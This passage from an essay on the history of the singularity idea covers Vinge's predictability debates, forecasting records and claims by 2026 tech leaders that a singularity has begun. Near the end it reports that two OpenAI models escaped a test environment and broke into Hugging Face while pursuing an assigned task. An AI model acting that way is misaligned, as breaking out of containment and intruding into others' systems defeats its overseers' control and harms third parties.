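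This is a good reply to the extreme claim, but the comparison is more worrying than Finney suggested. Natural selection fitted the insects' models to the world over millions of generations, and we mostly notice the species that coped. The dodo did not run from sailors because it had never met a predator like us. But people can at least reason about a danger before they meet it.

Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. He argued that a mind that can think abstractly can understand the general nature of a more capable one. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, argued by analogy that a computer with far more memory and speed is still the same kind of machine as a small one, while a wristwatch is a different kind. He saw no evidence of anything that exceeds us the way a computer exceeds a wristwatch.

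Sullivan's argument shows at most what people could understand with unlimited time. Checking a billion-step proof at one step per second, without sleeping, would take a person 32 years, and by then the mind that wrote it might have moved on to something else. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a July 1998 message that defended the study of many possible kinds of mind, raised a different difficulty, which is that the important concepts may be ones that minds like ours can't grasp. This seems hard to test, because nobody can give an example of a concept they are unable to have.

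Vinge had moved some way towards Hanson's view. He described a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose vast number of unconscious processes gave it extraordinarily good intuition. We could follow its decisions much as we follow an expert's hunches, knowing what it had decided but not why. In a later talk, however, which Brand summarised in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that its other side is unknowable.

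### Unpredictable to whom?

Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the singularity is a horizon, so nobody ever reaches it. As people enhance their minds, they see further ahead and still think of themselves as ordinary humans. He wrote that Internet users are already past it from the viewpoint of someone with no modern technology.

Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as that from a chimpanzee to a human. He also thought "horizon" suggested that the person who reaches the other side is the same one who set out. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which the word "enhanced" hardly describes. Lorrey's point is still important because it means that how unpredictable a future is depends on who is forecasting it, though that is little comfort to people who don't enhance themselves.

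### The chess argument

The event horizon school's strong claim, that superhuman minds are absolutely unpredictable, rests on an argument from chess. Suppose a weak player could always predict a much stronger player's next move. She could then make that move herself in every position, and she would be just as strong, which contradicts the assumption. (She could run a copy of a chess program to learn its moves, but then the copy would be doing the predicting.)

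The argument works for moves, but people also predict results. In his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky could only guess the move that looked best to him, so in any given position he would make the same guess for either player. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict the next move, but it does let him predict that Kasparov will probably win.

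A champion's results can be far easier to predict than his moves. Suppose an observer has a 40% chance of guessing each of a champion's moves, independently of the others. The chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 0.4⁴⁰, or about one in eight quadrillion. But if the champion is rated 400 points above his opponent, the observer can expect him to score about 91% of the points over a series of games.

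A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the odds of each bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. To predict Kasparov's result, the reader argued, you also need to know that he is trying to win. Strictly, complete odds for every possible position would be enough, but nobody has those, so in practice we rely on knowing the player's goal. If Kasparov is letting a child win, we would predict that he will lose.

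In chess, we know each player's goal, we can judge from past games who is stronger, and neither player can act outside the board. We might not know a new superhuman mind's goal, its relative strength, or the limits on its actions. Predicting who will win a chess game also leaves the final position largely unknown, because an enormous number of positions can be checkmate. Similarly, if a very capable AI really had the goal of eliminating malaria, we could predict that malaria would disappear, but not how, or what else the AI would change along the way. If two such AIs had conflicting goals and were about equally strong, we could not even predict which would succeed.

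### Physics, rivals and values

Damien Broderick suggested that perhaps nothing in our history except game theory and the laws of physics would be a good guide to life after his Spike. Nielsen gave examples of limits that physics places on future technology. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no technology will send signals faster than light. In 1982, two groups used quantum mechanics from the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They didn't need to know how future machines would work to find a permanent limit on them. Vinge had once suggested that superhumans could achieve any goal that a person can state and objectively check, but he accepted that Nielsen had found good exceptions. These limits are so loose, however, that they allow both a future in which people flourish and one in which everybody dies.

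Game theory would help us predict more about how superhumans would treat each other, but Yudkowsky questioned whether it would apply, since there might no longer be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent. This was a fair objection, but he made bolder predictions himself, including that superintelligences would be better than people at working out what is morally good and more likely to act on it. His argument that old assumptions would fail doesn't support this prediction.

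Yudkowsky also wrote a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to each man according to his profession. Vinge, the mathematician, finds it unknowable. Hanson, the economist, finds a rapid but knowable change like earlier revolutions, and Yudkowsky finds the triumph of intelligence. The parody is a good reason to distrust a forecast that draws on only one field.

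Nick Bostrom's comment "Singularity and Predictability" contains the best practical argument against the extreme claim that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity. If the claim is true, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody can tell which present actions would help. Anyone who works on making superhuman AI safe is therefore assuming that some prediction is possible.

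Bostrom predicted that competing superintelligences would behave in some ways as economic theory expects of rational agents, and that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The second prediction depends only on the assumption that more matter and energy help with most goals. It is hard to check by looking at the sky, because an expansion that started a thousand light years away and travelled at 90% of the speed of light would reach us only about 111 years after its first light did.

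Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was that the builders' values would determine the outcome. If a superintelligence can arrange matter as it likes, the world should move towards whatever state it values most. A forecaster would then need to know only what the builders want. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with unintended values. That exception looks much larger now than in 1998, because developers train networks whose goals they can't read from the weights. The proposal is still useful because it shows that a forecaster has to judge two uncertain things, what people will want and how well they can build it into a machine.

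Bostrom also distinguished predicting an outcome from understanding it. We might know that a superintelligence would fill the universe with pleasure without knowing what that pleasure would feel like or what arrangement of matter would produce the most of it.

### Wages among copied uploads

Hanson made the most detailed attempt to predict life beyond the point where Vinge thought prediction would fail. In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", and at greater length in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he assumed that uploads arrive before other kinds of human-level AI and then applied ordinary economics.

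If an accountant earns $40 an hour and an upload doing the same work costs $2 an hour to run, each new copy at first brings in $38 an hour more than it costs. People therefore keep making copies until competition drives the wage down to about $2. If computers get cheaper, the wage falls further. Only a few people have to agree to be copied, because each can become millions of workers. People with ordinary bodies could not live on such wages, but those who owned shares or land could become very rich, since total output would be growing extremely fast.

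Hanson's argument assumes only that uploads are cheap to copy and that many owners compete. It doesn't depend on what the uploads think, so it would also apply to any AI that could replace workers cheaply. Either assumption could fail, because a government could limit copying or a single owner could control the supply.

Hanson's forecast is a weaker test of Vinge's claim than it looks, because his uploads are human minds running faster, and Vinge's doubts were mostly about minds qualitatively better than ours. Hanson thought the age he described might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it.

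### Szabo's objection

In a 2011 blog post, the computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo objected to defining a singularity as a point past which we can't predict. By that definition, he argued, the stock market and most of the weather would be rolling singularities. He added that an unpredictable future is nothing new, since futurists have always been bad at their job.

One reader replied that we know a good deal about share prices and the climate. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, with occasional large crashes. Climate scientists argue about a few degrees of warming, not thousands. In Nielsen's terms, we can't predict tomorrow's exact share price, but we can give sensible probabilities to a range of prices. We can do this because the processes that produced past prices and weather still operate. Vinge expected superhuman minds to replace the process that produces history,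 which would make old statistics a poor guide even to the range of outcomes.

Markets and weather are poor counterexamples to Vinge, but Szabo offered a good one, literacy, in the discussion below his post. He asked how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society in which most people could read, or how many in the early 1950s had foreseen the sexual revolution. Nobody calls these changes singularities, although they too altered how history worked.

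Vinge's reply to Lorrey also applies here. He thought people had absorbed earlier changes because the human mind is flexible, but that the change he expected would exceed that flexibility. Literacy, one of the earlier changes, altered what people knew but left their brains much the same.

Forecasting records could help show who is right. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always answers 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, and good forecasters have a much lower one. If Vinge's mild claim is correct, the best forecasters' error should rise noticeably as superhuman minds take over more of the world's research, but it would reach 0.25 only if nothing could be known.

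## What became of the idea and its forecasts?

Some of the people who argued with Vinge on the Extropians' mailing list wanted to bring about the singularity. In 1991 one Extropian, Mark Potts, coined the word "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept, and it later came to mean an activist who worked towards it. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which described the singularity as possible, good for the world and worth working towards. He also said that it was a natural event with nothing mystical about it.

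In the same year, he co-founded the Singularity Institute, at first to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to how to make one safe. From then on, some of the people most convinced that an intelligence explosion would happen were also the most afraid of it.

The institute's Singularity Summits, held every year from 2006 to 2012, brought the idea to investors and journalists. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit and through it met Peter Thiel, who became one of the first investors in DeepMind, the AI company they founded with Mustafa Suleyman.

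In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited institute at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It ran a ten-week graduate programme and shorter courses for executives. It used "singularity" very broadly, since its mission was to teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to large problems, which doesn't require anyone to build a superhuman mind. In late 2012 it acquired the Summit and the name of the Singularity Institute, which had defended the narrow meaning of the word. The Singularity Institute then became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

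### Why researchers changed the word

The word "singularity" came to have too many meanings to be of much use in an argument. Bostrom avoided it in his 2014 book because of its many senses and its utopian associations. The computer scientist Grady Booch complained that it was imprecise and "filled with emotional and historic baggage". "Intelligence explosion" refers to a mechanism and "takeoff" to a period whose length people can debate, so someone can accept one without the other.

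AI companies also mostly use the newer terms when they describe their research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put "intelligence explosion" in its headline when Anthropic claimed to see "early signs" of AI helping to build itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential".

In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015 about the argument, without using the word "singularity". The researchers rated how likely it was to be broadly correct that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 12% called the argument quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely.

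In the first survey, 29% of respondents leaned towards the argument and 50% against it. That is a lot of support for an idea that many people considered science fiction, though well short of a majority. When the survey was repeated in 2022 and 2023, slightly more than half of respondents gave the argument at least an even chance, compared with half in the first survey. ChatGPT came out between the two repeats, yet opinion on this question barely moved. This may be because the question was about feedback and growth, and watching AI improve had taught researchers little about either. Only about a fifth of those invited to the first survey took part, and publishing in machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on how fast research can accelerate.

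### The rapture of the nerds

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The science journalist John Horgan used the phrase in 2008. He called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and thought engineers should work on poverty and climate change instead.

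The idea does resemble a religious belief. Enthusiasts expected a being far greater than themselves to bring about a transformation within their lifetimes, after which people would no longer have to die. *Time* magazine headlined its 2011 article on the subject "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". One friendly commentator, in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, had already placed the idea in a long tradition of thinking about human transcendence, most of it spiritual. A sceptic can add that people who fear death have a strong motive to believe such a forecast, and can always choose another date when one passes. If so, their confidence is a poor guide to what machines will do.

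Kurzweil replied that his predictions come from data. He said that computing has improved exponentially for a very long time and that his critics wrongly imagine progress as a straight line. In his 2005 book, he wrote that he began studying technology trends to decide when to launch his own inventions. His reply is a good defense of his predictions about computing power, but a much weaker one of his predictions about immortality, for which he has no comparable record to extend.

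Vinge's best reply to being compared with a prophet was how he treated his own forecast. He never promised salvation, and his NASA paper included human extinction among the possible outcomes. In 2007 he gave a talk on the possibility that he was wrong, and listed signs that would show it.

In any case, people's motives for believing in the singularity don't affect whether machines can design better machines. An astronomer who longs to see an eclipse may still have calculated the date correctly. A critic who wants to refute Good's argument has to show which step fails.

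We have to take most forecast dates on trust, so the forecasters' motives matter. The writer Kevin Kelly suggested that forecasters tend to place the singularity just before their own expected death. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this against 95 dated predictions of AI and found no such pattern. But they found that more than a third of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. This is a reason to distrust the dates, because a forecast in that range attracts interest with little risk to the forecaster of being proved wrong soon.

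### How have the dated forecasts done?

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the twentieth century | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010 | Missed, though the computing power arrived |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence; he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
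| Yudkowsky, as Broderick reported in 2000 | A singularity between 2005 and 2020 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, and intelligence far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005, repeated in 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 | Open |

Every forecast whose date has passed was too early. This poor record doesn't show that the event will never happen, because a forecaster can be right about what is coming and wrong by decades about when. The forecasts still open don't deserve credit yet, since they remain open mainly due to their later dates.

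Vinge's second forecast in the same paper was that people would have the "means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Nobody had created it by 2023, but the forecast is almost impossible to score, because we would only know we had the means if we had succeeded.

Moravec's failed forecast is the most informative. In 1988 he estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10¹³ calculations per second, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Virginia Tech built one for about $5 million in 2003. Hardware had improved faster than he predicted, but machine intelligence progressed far more slowly. Either the brain does much more computing than he thought, or computing power was not the main obstacle. Vinge had allowed for such a delay in 1993. He expected many false starts in developing the software, in which case self-aware machines would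 arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

Kurzweil's 2029 date has an unusually clear test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test, by convincing judges it was human, before the end of 2029. Each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil therefore has a reasonable chance of winning, although a two-hour interview is much harder to pass than a five-minute chat. Even if a computer passes, that would not show that a machine can do everything a person can, let alone that the singularity will follow by 2045.

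### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge put less weight on dates than on warning signs. In *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), he advised preparing several scenarios and then watching for symptoms of each. Three of his four scenarios were built on different futures for Moore's law.

Vinge's 1993 paper gives three symptoms of an approaching singularity. Other creative people would find it as hard to imagine the future as science-fiction writers already did. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite did truly productive work and technological unemployment finally arrived. New ideas would spread ever faster, so that even radical ones soon became commonplace. He thought that ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture in the 1960s took about eighteen months by 1993.

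The third symptom, the faster spread of ideas, is easy to find in 2026. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that would have astonished them in 2020, and most now find them ordinary. However, the Internet would probably have sped up the spread of ideas without any superhuman mind, so this symptom can't be used to tell a singularity from good communications. The first symptom, difficulty imagining the future, has the same weakness because it has many possible causes.

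Changes in work are a better test. Programming is highly skilled, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the kind of automation Vinge meant, but mass unemployment has not followed. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentions thousands of job cuts that companies attributed to AI, but that is a small share of the American labour force of about 170 million, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

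### What would failure have looked like?

In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) defined the singularity as the point at which people create, or become, creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic future. He answered "About four hours" when asked how long AIs might be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them.

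If it failed, he thought the likeliest reason was that nobody would work out how to write the software. He called the result the Age of Failed Dreams, and it would develop in stages:

1. Programming remains a job for software engineers, and big projects that try to use the growing power of computers fail more and more spectacularly.
2. Attempts at complete automation end in disasters, such as a bug that sends a dozen aircraft to the same place at the same time.
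3. Customers stop buying faster hardware because nobody can make good use of it, so Moore's law ends with no physical barrier in sight.
4. Research on new materials stagnates for lack of better computers.
5. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do nanotechnology's general-purpose assemblers.

People would be left with superb entertainment and huge databases that no software could use properly. In 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes would be asking where the singularity was.

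By 2026 the third stage, on which the later ones depend, had not happened. Demand for advanced chips is instead so strong that spending on AI has become an important support for the American economy and stock market. The first sign has partly failed too, since software engineers now delegate much of their programming to AI. Large software systems still fail badly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights, but customers didn't give up on better computers. General-purpose assemblers have not arrived, as Vinge's failure scenario predicts, but they would also be missing if a singularity were further off.

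Two years earlier, Vinge had suggested that such a failure might come from a law under which the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Every tenfold increase in hardware would then add the same amount. Something like this seems to have happened, since each tenfold increase in training computing adds a roughly constant number of points to Epoch's index. It didn't produce an Age of Failed Dreams, because each step let the models do more work that customers would pay for. Logarithmic progress on a test can be very valuable if gaining the next few points means a model can write most of a company's software.

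The evidence counts strongly against the particular failure that Vinge described, but it doesn't show that a singularity is coming. AI could remain useful and profitable for decades without surpassing people in every dimension, a possibility Vinge's scenarios didn't cover.

His other scenarios were about how humanity might fare over the long term without superhuman minds. In one, countries returned to nuclear confrontation and destroyed civilisation in a "bad afternoon". In another, population fell peacefully and everyone became rich and well educated. A third, which he thought more plausible than this golden age, was an endless cycle of disasters and recoveries in which archaeologists would dig through old software for lost techniques. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space, partly so that humanity's future would no longer depend on what happened on Earth alone.

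### Altman's gentle singularity

Vinge had looked for signs of the singularity, but some technology leaders later began to announce that it had started. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main evidence was that scientists were already using AI to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", acknowledging that it is not the same as an AI updating its own code without help. He also described slower feedback loops, in which profits pay for more data centres and robots eventually build more robots.

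Altman said that progress follows "one smooth curve", an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This undermines his announcement, because an exponential curve has no special point that could be an event horizon, and the singularity was as much under way in 1965 as in 2025. He can't have meant that the future had become unpredictable either, because the same essay forecast AI systems with novel insights for 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks for 2027. He may have meant that the process could no longer be reversed, but that is a forecast about what people and companies will do, and nobody could have observed it in 2025.

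His forecast for 2026 has been fairly accurate. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes mathematicians who used a Gemini model to attempt about 700 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. By August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI was saying that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

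The word "gentle" is harder to justify, because smooth progress can still lead to a bad outcome. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He still described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, so his claim was stronger but no more precise. The podcast came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed the analyst Brian Jackson, who pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task that people had given them and that OpenAI had been able to shut them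 down. The break-in is a serious warning about control, but it is not evidence of runaway improvement, because a model can escape a badly built test environment without being able to design a better model.

### Musk, Stripe and Hassabis

Elon Musk made his claim in January 2026, as his AI company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. LaPresse (2026) reported that he described the singularity as a point of no return at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. Ma (2026) reported that in February he called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity. By the summer he was arguing that "AI is already superhuman at many things."

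This isn't enough by his own definition, which refers to human intelligence as a whole. AI has surpassed people at many things, as pocket calculators did at arithmetic. Musk's record also gives little reason to rely on his judgement. Electrek (2026) notes that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't come.

Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, gave the most exact date. In February they suggested that the first quarter of 2026 might be "the first quarter of the singularity", and in an August letter Stripe told investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they meant a major inflection point in long-term trends. TechSpot quotes Stripe's admission in the letter that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked".

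This is a modest definition, and Stripe's figures could in principle support it. The company's revenue was 41% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But the 34% growth Axios reports for 2025 is in payment volume, so the two figures don't show that growth sped up. Stripe's revenue is also an odd measure of change in the whole economy, because 88% of the private AI companies on a well-known Forbes list build on its platform. A boom in AI spending would raise that revenue whether or not AI was improving itself. The letter also used the claim to argue for staying private.

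Hassabis was more careful. He ended Google's annual developer conference in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, Albergotti (2026) asked him about the remark, and he said he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". Under that definition, the statement can't be false. A month later, at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people would realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills. This claim is better because it places the main event in the future and we can check it in 2036.

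### Clark's lecture

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, though he didn't expect it in 2026. His evidence was a set of tests on parts of AI research. In one, Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. In another test, AI agents fine-tune small models. The best of them scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for human teams. Clark concluded that AI could automate much of AI engineering but could not yet invent radical new ideas.

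In October, Jack Clark told an audience of finance officials in Bangkok that there was convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* quotes him as saying, "The singularity is here." He meant a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up discoveries, and those discoveries make better AI possible.

This fits his forecast in May only if a loop still counts when people are an essential part of it. He is right that such a loop has begun, but it began decades ago, when engineers first used computers to design computers. A stricter standard requires AI to sustain the acceleration, and measurements so far suggest that the loop isn't yet strong enough to do that. People still choose the research goals, check the results and run the data centres.

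Clark also presented what he called an outlandish scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which American output rises from about $30.8 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is a rise of 43%, or about 9.4% a year over four years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. At that rate, output would still take nearly eight years to double, which is too slow for even a "slow" takeoff by Christiano's test. The growth rate is also less than a third of the one Davidson called explosive. Even if this counted as a singularity, it would be a much smaller event than the one Vinge described.

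### The reply from Sydney

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered Altman within days in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They argued that the term has a precise meaning, which they took from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, too fast for people to predict or control. They thought today's AI neither exceeds human intelligence nor improves itself in this way.

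Their first argument is that a trained model can't change itself. Its weights are fixed, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. Making it smarter requires a new training run, which people have to start. They accept that AI helps with parts of training, such as generating data and writing code.

The facts are right, but they don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's machine designs a better machine, and it could do that without changing itself. The important question is how much of the design work people still do. Riemer and Peter make a stronger argument when they point out that every such loop still begins with people.

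Their second argument is that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Human intelligence depends on having a body, with needs and a stake in the world, while AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity, and it explains why people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it has surpassed us. It is weaker against Vinge, whose 2007 definition requires machines to be better in every dimension and so needs no overall score. A runaway also doesn't require machines to resemble people, because skill at AI research would be enough for Chalmers's argument.

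Riemer and Peter were also too confident about the definition. Vinge did not limit the singularity to machines, and his definition changed even within his 1993 paper. That inconsistency is a large part of why Altman, Musk and the Collisons could all announce a singularity in the same year and mean different things.
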